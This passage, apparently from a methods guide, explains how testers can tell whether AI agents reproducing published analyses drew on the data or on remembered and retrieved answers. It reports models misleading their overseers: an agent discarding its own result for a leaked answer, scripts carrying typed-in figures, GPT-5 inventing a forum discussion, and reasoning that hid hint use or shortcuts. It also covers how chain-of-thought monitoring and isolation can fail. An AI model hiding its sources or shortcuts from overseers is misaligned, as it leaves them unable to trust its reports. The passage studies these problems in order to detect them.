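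The benchmark can't show how often such a prompt makes an agent search for an analysis that matches the published number. Apart from the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that the original code reproduces exactly, so an agent that runs the code already has the published number. Testing for this behavior would require studies whose code and paper disagree.

Holtdirk and colleagues let their agent write its own analysis, which gave it more freedom to search for a particular result, yet they found smaller effects. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 82% of studies when told to act as a supportive analyst who expected the claim to hold up, 77% when told to act as a skeptical one, and 80% with neutral instructions. But both slanted prompts also told the agent to be fair and to commit to one analysis, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues invited theirs to try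 several and choose the one closest to the paper. The two studies differ in many other ways, but inviting the agent to choose by closeness is probably the more harmful instruction, so a tester should leave it out.

### Asking the model to name the study

After anonymising the files, the tester can check whether the model can still identify the paper they came from. Alizadeh and colleagues gave each agent a form with blank fields for the paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code filled in all four correctly for six of the 54 papers (11.1%). Codex did so for none, and usually answered that it didn't know.

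Requiring all four fields to be correct is a strict test. Claude Code got the title right for 18.5% of papers and the authors right for 20.4%, so it may have recognised about a fifth of the papers. It got the year right for 48.1%, but this is much weaker evidence of recognition, because only a few years are plausible and the code may give hints. The journal is also fairly easy to guess, since the benchmark draws mostly on a few leading general science journals and their sister titles.

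Recognition on this scale can't explain Claude Code's high score. Suppose it recognised 11 papers and remembered every answer in them. Those papers would cover about 45 of the 221 tasks, and excluding those tasks would lower its accuracy only from 93.4% to about 92%.

This calculation assumes that the model knew nothing about the papers it failed to name, which the test can't establish. A model may know a study's main finding but not connect it with a folder of unlabelled survey variables, or it may make the connection only halfway through the analysis, when it sees a familiar result. The question is therefore worth repeating after the run, in a separate session with the agent's output added to the files. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had partial exposure to some studies. They also point out that Codex named none of the papers and still got 62.1% of the tasks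 right, so the tasks don't require an agent to know where they came from.

### Asking for the result

A more direct test is to name the study and ask the model what it found. Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference for each of the 180 papers in their sample and the claim under test, but no data. They asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper found, and what the direction of the effect, the main test statistic and the sample size were. They also asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They converted the answers to Cohen's d and planned to flag a study as possibly contaminated if the recalled effect was within 0.05 of the published one.

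The model reported knowing 14 of the papers. None of its answers fell within 0.05 of the published effect, or even within 0.20.

The absence of hits is less reassuring than it looks, because even blind guessing would probably have produced some. If the model had guessed a moderate effect of 0.4 for each of the 14 papers, and a third of the true effects lay within 0.20 of that guess, the chance that all 14 guesses would miss is (2/3)^14, or about 0.3%. More likely, the model often left the number blank, since the prompt told it not to guess and allowed it to answer "unknown". The result therefore mostly shows which statistics the model would state under those instructions.

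A model could also have learned a lot about a study and still pass this test. For example, it could have learned that a treatment raised trust by a few points and that the result was barely significant, without learning the t-statistic. That would be enough for it to choose one regression over another.

A tester can make the probe more sensitive by asking the question several times in different words and by adding a version that requires the model to give its best guess. The tester should score these guesses separately, because some will be right by luck.

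A model that fails a recall prompt may still be able to produce the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a published account of how the model LLaMA-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Each time, Claude said that it didn't recognise the account and couldn't name the components involved. But it often went on to describe a plausible mechanism, in which LLaMA-7B links each object to its box, looks up the box named in the question, and copies out the object. This broadly matched the published account. Researchers have documented only a small number of such mechanisms, so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being right.

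When there are too many studies to probe thoroughly, testers should start with the most cited. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict the results of published biological screens. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do worse on more recent screens, but a regression showed that citation counts largely explained the trend. Other authors are more likely to have discussed a highly cited result, which gives a model more chances to learn it. Highly cited screens might also be easier to predict, so the regression doesn't prove memorisation. But it suggests that testers comparing older and newer analyses should match them on citations as well as difficulty.

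### Running the task without data or code

In a no-data run, the agent gets the real questions but can't do the analysis. Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. The table compares these scores with those from ordinary runs. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference.

| Model | Score with code tools | Score without code tools |
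|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% |

Ye and colleagues call the second column memorisation rates and think leakage is not a concern because every rate is below 9%. But for o3 and o4-mini, the rate is more than half the ordinary score. GPT-5's rate is a tenth of its ordinary score, so its results are much better evidence that it did the analysis. A tester could drop every task that a model sometimes gets right without code and recalculate its score on the rest.

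The "memorisation rate" can also overstate how much a model has memorised, because a correct answer in these runs may be a guess. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. A model that gives this figure without the catalogue has almost certainly seen it before. Another task is to find the masses at which black hole mergers are most common. Other papers have also estimated these masses, so a model could get close without remembering the paper used for the task.

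Ye and colleagues note that these rates also do not set an upper limit on recall. A model might fail to produce a number when asked for it without context and still recognise it when its own code prints something similar.

Wan and Zhu (2026) ran a comparable test on newer models in *TwinLab-Bench*. Each of their 52 tasks gives an agent a real laboratory's records up to a certain date. The agent can spend a budget on further experiments, which another agent simulates from the rest of the records. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2 out of 100 with the budget and passed none of the tasks without it.

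This is strong evidence that the score depends on the experiments, but weaker evidence that the model didn't know the answers. Wan and Zhu give separate marks for stating the right conclusion and for supporting it with evidence from the current run. A report that falls short on any core item scores zero, so a model that remembered the conclusion could still fail for lack of evidence. To measure recall, a tester should look only at the marks for the conclusion or use a separate closed-book test, as Wan and Zhu also did.

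Agents that aren't given the data can score far higher when the questions are multiple choice. They scored 83% on Zhang and Li's questions about single-cell biology.

### Setting a chance baseline

A no-data score means little until the tester knows what guessing would score. The simplest baseline is to give the same answer every time, using whichever answer is right most often. For the regression coefficients that Kohler and colleagues used, that answer is "positive", which is right 68% of the time.

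The baseline also helps in reading the ordinary scores. Suppose an agent derives the sign correctly for a share k of the coefficients and says "positive" for the rest. Its score s will then be

s = k + (1 − k) × 0.68, so k = (s − 0.68) / 0.32.

The weakest agent in that study matched 75% of the signs, which gives a k of about 0.22, and the strongest matched 91%, which gives a k of about 0.72. The raw scores are 16 points apart, but by this measure the strongest agent derived more than three times as many signs as the weakest.

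The same baseline determines how many signs a model must get right without the data to suggest that it knows something. With 25 coefficients, always answering "positive" gets 17 right on average. A model would need at least 22 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Even that threshold assumes the 25 signs are independent, which is doubtful if they come from the same table.

A constant answer is a weak baseline, because a model with some general knowledge can beat it without having read the paper. For example, it will guess that education raises wages and that unemployment lowers them. The tester can estimate how much this knowledge helps by giving the same no-data questions to a model of similar ability whose training ended before the study appeared. If the older model scores just as well, general knowledge is enough to explain the result. If the newer model does much better, it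 has probably seen something about the study.

The right baseline depends on the type of question. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, 89 tasks require a number, usually to several decimal places, which a model would almost never get right by chance. Another 29 have yes-or-no answers. Some of these are about whether an effect is significant, and "yes" is a good guess for them because published papers tend to report significant effects.

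Always giving the same answer can score higher than the agent does. Holtdirk and colleagues report that their agent reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of cases. But the agent was given the claim with its direction, and one of its three permitted answers was "same conclusion as original study". An agent that always picked this option would have scored 100%. The tested agent didn't simply agree every time, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how often its agreement came from the data.

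For numerical answers with a tolerance, the tester can measure the rate of chance agreement by comparing the agent's estimate for each study with the published effects of all the other studies and counting how often they agree within the tolerance. If 10% of these mismatched pairs agree to within 0.05, then about 10% of the correctly matched pairs could also agree by luck.

### Knowing the answer without relying on it

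Even if a probe shows that the model knows the published answer, the agent may still have worked from the evidence. The best example so far is the Claude agent that Haklay and colleagues studied.

Researchers tested an AI research agent on six published analyses. One of them explains how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It assigns 18 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, to six groups with different roles. For each head, the agent received results from some initial experiments, proposed three to five hypotheses, and designed further experiments to choose between them. It repeated this until it was ready to answer, averaging 14 tool calls per component across all six analyses. A second model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations with the published ones.

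The transcripts look like real research. The agent noticed that one head attended to the person who wasn't giving. It then tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people, and concluded that the head identifies human recipients. The original paper calls this a "name mover" head, a term the agent didn't use here.

Claude could already recite most of the published account. Given only the account's name and one example sentence, it put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, identifying each by layer and number, though it also added two wrong heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so Claude couldn't have done this by guessing. Yet Claude never mentioned knowing the account while it worked, and its explanations had flaws, which is odd for an agent that could have recited the published ones.

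The evidence that the model was using the experiments comes from a test in which the researchers mixed random noise into the results. The noise was a shuffled copy of each set of numbers, and its share ranged from zero to 100%. The model's accuracy dropped once noise made up more than about 70% of the results. The researchers repeated the test with three random seeds.

The agent could have kept its accuracy below 70% without using its memory. Suppose the true result gives the name "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. In a mixture that is 70% shuffled, the random word gets 0.63 and "Mary" still gets about 0.27, far more than any remaining word. If the shuffle differs from one sentence to the next, the random word changes each time while the right name stays second, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

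At higher levels, the agent could have relied on memory, because it could see the layer and number of the head it was studying and the list it had memorised was organised by layer and number. The drop suggests it mostly followed the experiments, even when they were misleading. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memory alone can't explain the agent's behaviour.

The fully shuffled runs are the best test for any remaining influence of memory, because their experimental results contain no usable information. The largest groups have four heads each, so an agent could be right 22% of the time by giving all 18 heads the role of one of those groups. Accuracy well above that would have to come from recall or from guesses based on a head's position. Even if accuracy were near 22%, memory could still have played a smaller role in the ordinary runs by helping the agent choose which hypothesis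 to test first.

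## Restricting and logging what the agent retrieves

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that marks each problem as open or solved, and he called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot reported his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted the post.

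The claim had grown with each post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" one problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported ten such problems that were "listed as open". Weil changed "listed as open" to "unsolved" in his post.

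Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe the work in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. Anyone who read those instructions would have known that the answers came from retrieval, but this was much harder to tell from the answers alone because some of the sources were obscure. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general theorem and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

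Similar cases have turned up since. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that they addressed 13, of which eight already had a solution in the literature and five seemed new. The survey also describes a public register of AI results on Erdős problems, with roughly 60 entries where AI worked largely alone and nobody has found comparable earlier work, and about 25 where somebody later found such work. Careful screening can also miss existing solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from research problems, dropped a group-theory problem on re-review because the answer was already in the literature.

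AI systems now solve some problems that nobody had solved before. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of 68 open Erdős problems on a budget of $300 per problem. An AI that is announced to have solved an open problem could therefore have worked out the solution itself or retrieved an existing one. To tell which, a tester needs to know what the agent could access and what it read.

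### Choosing what the agent can reach

The tester can cut off the web, block particular sites, supply a fixed collection of documents, or leave the web open and log everything.

Cutting off the web gives the most certainty that the agent did not look up the expert's conclusion. This suits a reproduction, where the data, the codebook and a description of the methods should be enough. It is less realistic, because a human analyst would look up how a statistical package computes its standard errors or why a survey changed its wording in 2012. The tester can make the test somewhat more realistic by putting the software manuals in the agent's folder.

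A blocklist keeps most of the web available, but the tester has to know which pages contain the answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard this is even for benchmark questions. The owners of two benchmarks restrict who can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies with the answers. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers filter a dataset out of their training text. A published finding is likely to appear in even more places, such as the preprint, the author's slides, a press release and every later paper that cites it. Date filters also let some answers through.

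One way to build a better blocklist is to first have a separate agent search for the published answer, then block whatever it finds. A failed search is also useful as evidence that the literature probably contains no solution. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate", and Bloom and other mathematicians now post failed searches of this kind on the Erdős site. But a search can miss a published solution, since people had already looked without success for many of the solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature.

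With a fixed collection, the agent searches documents that the tester has chosen and saved. The best-known example is *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues), which pairs 100,195 documents with hard factual questions from the older BrowseComp benchmark. The researchers gave the model o3 each question with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting every clue in the question. Human annotators then checked the pages and marked the passages that justified each clue. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results as distractors. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours, and the final benchmark kept 830 of the 1,266 original questions.

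In return, every agent searches the same documents, and other researchers can repeat the test later. Scores also depend heavily on the search tool. GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly with no documents, 56% with a standard keyword search, and 70% with a stronger search model. With Google it scored 59.9%. If two agents used different search engines on the open web, a 14-point gap between them might be due entirely to the search engines.

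A fixed collection loses some realism. Chen and colleagues note that theirs has only text, so it lacks interactive pages and unparsed PDFs, and that o3's habits may have influenced which pages it includes. Their collection also deliberately contains the answers, because the benchmark tests whether agents can find them. To test whether an agent can reach an expert's conclusion independently, a tester would instead build the collection from background literature that predates the expert's analysis and remove anything that reports the result.

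Letting the agent search freely and logging everything it retrieves is the most realistic option, but it doesn't stop the agent from finding the answer. The tester learns afterwards which runs this happened in and has to discard them or score them separately. If it happens in most runs, too few may be left to support a conclusion. The discarded runs also won't be a random sample, because the best-known findings are the easiest to come across.

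### What the log should record

A log is useful if someone who wasn't there can work out what the agent had seen at each point. It should contain:

- every search query, word for word, since a query that includes the paper's title or the expected result shows what the agent was looking for
- every address that a search returned, and which of them the agent opened
- the text that the agent actually received from each page
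- every file that the agent or its scripts opened, including files outside its folder
- the time of each action
- the step at which the published answer first appears anywhere in the record, and the agent's own best answer just before it.

Addresses alone don't reliably show what an agent read, but testers are most likely to leave out the returned text because the addresses seem sufficient. Pages can change or be taken down. Han and colleagues asked for the removal of several of the copies they found, so some of the addresses in their logs may no longer work. A list of addresses would also overstate what the agent had seen if it received only part of a page. In BrowseComp-Plus, each search result shows the first 512 tokens of a document, and for 13.5% of the questions, that excerpt leaves out the answer in every document that contains it.

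An agent's citations are no substitute for a log of what it retrieved, either. With the stronger search model, GPT-5 cited 77% of the relevant documents it retrieved, and o3 cited 60%.

Timestamps matter most when several agents share a machine. If two of them report the same unusual estimate, the timestamps show which one had it first and whether the other opened that agent's files before reporting it too.

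A tester can distinguish two runs that look identical at the end by checking the step at which the answer first appears. Suppose an agent's regression gives 0.18 at step 12, and the agent opens a page reporting 0.18 at step 20. The agent already had the number, though the page may have affected its confidence. If the agent had opened the page at step 5 instead, the reported figure may have influenced its choice of control variables. To allow this comparison, the tester can tell the agent to write down a provisional estimate before its first search.

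Many commercial products don't supply such a log. They typically return a finished report and a list of web addresses, so a tester who needs the full record has to run the agent through software that keeps one.

### How often a search turns up the answer

Search-time contamination happens when an agent's search turns up the test question together with its answer. Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured it on three common AI benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in many fields, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. They ran three search agents from Perplexity and checked every URL the agents retrieved for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face.

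The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 2% and 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset, and reported the dataset's answer instead.

On HLE, accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions for one agent and 20 points higher for another. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence, because it compares the same questions with and without the leak. It also revealed an effect on GPQA that the first comparison had missed, where accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions but one agent still did worse on them when it lost access to the site.

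If the 15% means percentage points, the leak raised the overall HLE score by only about half a point (0.034 × 15). That is small, but Han and colleagues point out that o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2 points apart on this benchmark.

They acknowledge that their check was crude. It flagged a page if the address contained "huggingface" and a short string such as "hle", so it would also flag a dataset with "athlete" in its name. It could not detect answers on any other site. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore applies only to one company's agents in mid-2025.

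Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at the text of the pages as well as the addresses. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three types of contamination:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: a search returns an address that suggests a copy of the benchmark, such as a dataset page or an exam-preparation site. They detected this by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
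- Question-context leakage: a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. They measured the longest string of characters shared by the page and the question, divided by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged this.

The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose full record is available. The table shows how often its current answer was correct on the turn when a page revealed the answer and on the next turn.

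| Benchmark | Times an answer appeared | Correct at that turn | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical) | 56 | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| HLE (medical) | 5 | 20% | 100% |

The jumps in accuracy are partly an artefact, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn as wrong if the agent hadn't answered yet. But with the other two types, accuracy fell after a suspicious address appeared and rose only modestly, or not at all, after the question's wording appeared. The agent also sometimes answered wrongly at first because the page listed the options in a different order, then corrected itself a turn or two later.

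Still, on four of the benchmarks, an agent that had seen the wording of the question became 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to see the answer at any later turn. The estimate for HLE was too uncertain to use. A tester could have the software stop a run as soon as the agent retrieves the question.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. This matches the gap between the agent's HLE score overall (24.8%) and on the questions where no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). But the detector found the leaked answer itself for only three of the 149 HLE questions. Unless it missed some, leaked answers could have added at most two points, and the rest of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

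MedMCQA is more informative because the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of its questions. Excluding those questions would lower the agent's accuracy from 87% to about 85%. The drop is small because the agent also did well on the other questions.

Commercial agents can also be exposed to an answer without relying on it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so it can't have needed many of those pages. Either result alone could mislead a tester, since the 60% would suggest that the score was worthless and the two accuracies might not reveal the leak.

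Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%. Limiting an agent to reputable sources therefore doesn't prevent leaks if the test's answers came from those sources. For a test on published research, a database of journal abstracts may be the most important source to block.

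### An isolated reproduction, step by step

Kohler and colleagues built the most thorough published system for keeping results away from an agent that reproduces social-science papers, after agents in early versions copied the results they could see. The final system works as follows:

1. A model writes the description of the methods that the agent receives in place of the paper. Its instructions forbid any statement of an effect's direction or size, as well as the numbers themselves. It must follow every cross-reference, so if the paper says that an appendix lists the control variables, it has to find the list and copy it out.
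2. A second process reads the tables from images of the pages and makes the blank copies for the agent, deleting the significance stars along with the values. The researchers checked 24 tables by hand and found only occasional small errors, all in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages.
3. A model picks out the data files, choosing the least processed version available. This should also help keep saved results out of the agent's folder.
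4. The agent works in a folder that contains the instructions, the methods, the blank tables and a link to the data. It writes a separate script for each table. Its instructions forbid it to leave the folder or look for the paper, and the researchers switched off web access as far as each agent's software allowed.
5. After the run, a program extracts every absolute file path and web address from the log and classifies each as allowed or forbidden. It also flags commands that can download files.
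6. A model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log and looks for forbidden access. For each suspected breach it gives the lines concerned, the severity, its confidence and its reasoning. The researchers inspected the serious cases by hand and repeated any run in which the agent had broken the rules.
7. The same model reads the agent's scripts and looks for results that the agent typed in rather than computed from the data.

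Steps 5 and 6 compensate for each other's weaknesses. The scan is repeatable but can't account for what a file was for. The reviewer can follow what the agent was doing, but it raised too many false alarms. It also saw shortened outputs, so it could have missed a result in the middle of a long output.

The last step can catch an agent that remembers a coefficient and types it into its script, which the other steps can't do because the agent has opened no forbidden file. Of 335 runs, the reviewer classed 293 as clean and 42 as containing typed-in results to some degree. The clean runs had better grades, averaging 3.03 on a scale from 0 to 5 compared with 2.55 for the others. If the typed-in numbers had usually been correct memories of the paper, the runs containing them would more likely have had the better grades. Perhaps agents typed in numbers mainly when their code had failed. Kohler and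 colleagues say the comparison doesn't establish whether typing in a number changed the result of any particular run.

They conclude that the audits together indicate real reimplementation rather than retrieval or memorisation. The evidence against retrieval is fairly strong, but the evidence against memorisation is weaker because the agent's instructions include the paper's title. An agent that recognised the title and chose the specification that gives the result it remembered would pass all three audits. Leaving out the title would have no downside, though the research question and table captions might still identify a well-known paper.

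The original paper and code were also on the same machine as the agent, outside its folder. Keeping them on another machine would be safer, because the test then wouldn't depend on the agent obeying its instructions. The tester can also have the operating system record which files are opened, since a scan of the log finds only the paths that appear in it.

### What a clean log can miss

Software that looks for matching text will miss a paraphrase. With the measure that Wang and colleagues used, a page that rewords a 300-character question scores only 10% if the longest run of text they share is 30 characters. The paper that solves Erdős problem 515 would probably score close to zero, because it uses different vocabulary and never states the problem. A model that compares meaning does better, but on Medbullets, the DeepSeek judge still missed about one in six of the leaked answers that human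 annotators had identified.

A page can also reveal an answer without stating it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the author's web page lists all seven but never gives the total. Similarly, an agent can infer the sign of an effect from a news report that a government has extended a training scheme "after a successful evaluation", even if the report contains no statistics.

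A tester can check for both problems by giving the saved text to a separate model that has no access to the data and asking it for the conclusion. If the model answers correctly much more often with the text than without it, the text revealed the answer. Chen and colleagues used a version of this test to check their collection. GPT-4.1 answered 3.9% of the questions correctly with no documents and 93.5% with all the supporting ones, although some of those only implied the answer.

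The log also has to be complete, and switching off the web doesn't guarantee that an agent stays isolated. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a case where isolation had failed.

Even a complete log with no trace of the answer rules out only retrieval. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematicians Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 how many constraints a certain type of error-correcting code needs, a question that had interested them for years. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer, at one point inventing a forum discussion in which one of them had received it. When they challenged it, it gave a short, correct proof that the number is at least half the size of the underlying graph. They then found a construction showing that this bound is exact, and were excited to have a full solution. But a paper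 by the mathematician Noga Alon had given the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound as GPT-5's.

Guruswami and Gopalan think GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without realising where it came from. That seems likely, but GPT-5 may have derived the proof itself. The proof applies a classical theorem, and on other attempts GPT-5 set the problem up correctly but reached a weaker bound, as someone working it out might. A retrieval log would show whether GPT-5 had opened Alon's paper during the conversation. If it hadn't, the tester couldn't tell from the log whether GPT-5 had recalled the proof or derived it, and would have to look for signs of recall in the rest of the transcript.

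## Looking for signs of copying in the reasoning, the code and the errors

If an agent relies on its memory of the expert's work, a log of the files and web pages it opened won't show this, but other parts of the run may. A tester can check the agent's reasoning for details that nobody gave it, compare its code with the original code, and see whether it repeats the expert's mistakes.

### Details the agent was never given

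Suppose a survey paper leaves out everyone interviewed after 12 March because a flood disrupted the fieldwork, and only the paper mentions the flood. An agent that has the data but not the paper drops the same people and gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that the agent remembers the paper. If the agent had only controlled for age and sex, that would not suggest copying, because most analysts do that.

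Before opening the transcript, the tester should list the original authors' unusual choices, leaving out any that the supplied files mention or imply. A tester who reads the transcript first will find plenty of things that look familiar. If there are many runs, a second model can read the transcripts.

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, used a model in this way to check agents that rebuild scientific software. They gave four agents the training data for three published tools and either the abstract or the full text of each tool's paper. The agents had 12 hours on one GPU, without internet access, to build something that worked as well. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the transcripts for details of the original software that weren't in the supplied materials. The researchers told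 it to ignore the tool's name, standard programming choices and anything in the supplied files. It labelled a run "clear" if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details, and "suggestive" if the signs were inconclusive.

It found clear evidence of recall in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in 17. All 7 clear cases and 10 of the suggestive ones involved the oldest tool, which dates from 2022 and which other people have reimplemented most often. Recall would produce this pattern, since the model has had more chances to learn about that tool.

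Some of the flags are probably mistakes. The judge flagged 14 of the 36 runs in which the agent had the full paper, but only 10 of the 36 in which it had the abstract. Supplying the paper should have lowered the count, because the agent could then have read more of the details instead of recalling them. The judge probably overlooked that some of the details it flagged were in the paper. It also flagged three runs on a tool whose code has never been public, although the model could have read that tool's paper during training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out that the judge was a weaker model reading long transcripts written by stronger ones, and could have missed some signs of recall and wrongly flagged others. A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same judge on tasks from after the agent's training cut-off, where the agent should have nothing to recall.

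### Why silence proves little

The Claude agent that could recite the published account of GPT-2's components never mentioned it while working. Experiments with hints give some idea of how common such omissions are.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The six types of hint included an answer suggested by the user and an answer placed in the question's metadata. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When further training taught models to exploit the hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

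Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a tester can't assume a single rate for all models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an agent's report is a poor substitute for its reasoning. These figures also depend on the counting method. Young had earlier classified the same cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

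Recall may be harder to detect than the use of a hint. A model can quote a hint from its prompt, but it may be unable to distinguish a remembered answer from its own idea. Training may also make it less likely to mention useful information. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correctly remembered result is more like a helpful hint, so a model may not mention it either.

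Developers can make the problem worse by training on the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one training run where the scoring system could see the model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The first run was small and no released model came from it, but a developer who penalised agents for admitting that they recognised a paper might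 get a similar result.

Other kinds of training can also make reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This happened when the training included a penalty for straying too far from the model's original behaviour.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning can still reflect how the model reached its answer, and a model can also mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair criticism of the percentages above, but it doesn't help the tester much. An agent might describe every step of its regression accurately and still have chosen that regression because it gave the number the agent remembered.

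The transcripts are still worth reading, because an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent that relies on a remembered answer admits it 25% of the time, and an agent that doesn't rely on one appears to admit it 1% of the time. An admission is then 25 times as likely from the first agent, so it raises a reader's estimate that the agent relied on a remembered answer from 50% to 96%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, so it lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. If the first agent admitted reliance 90% of the time, silence would lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

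Reading the agent's reasoning also takes little effort and can catch things that other checks miss. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o could detect when o3-mini, a stronger model, took shortcuts in coding tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends using this monitoring alongside other methods and warns that changes in how developers train models could make it less informative.

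### Comparing the code

When an agent writes its own code, the tester can compare it with the original authors' code. This comparison makes no sense if the agent was given their code to run.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues split each agent's Python code into tokens, such as names, numbers and symbols, and looked for stretches of at least 25 tokens that exactly matched the original. They measured overlap as the share of the agent's tokens that fall inside such stretches. Requiring 25 tokens, roughly two or three lines, avoids counting every routine command as copied.

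Their results for the oldest tool are below. The score is the performance of the agent's tool as a percentage of the original's, and all overlaps and scores are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Supplied text | Runs flagged | Code overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 2 clear, 1 suggestive | 6.3% | 101.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paper | 1 clear, 1 suggestive | 1.6% | 109.5% |
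| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | None | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paper | 2 suggestive | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 1 clear, 1 suggestive | 0.1% | 87.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Paper | 3 clear | 2.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 2 suggestive | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Paper | 3 suggestive | 0.2% | 76.7% |

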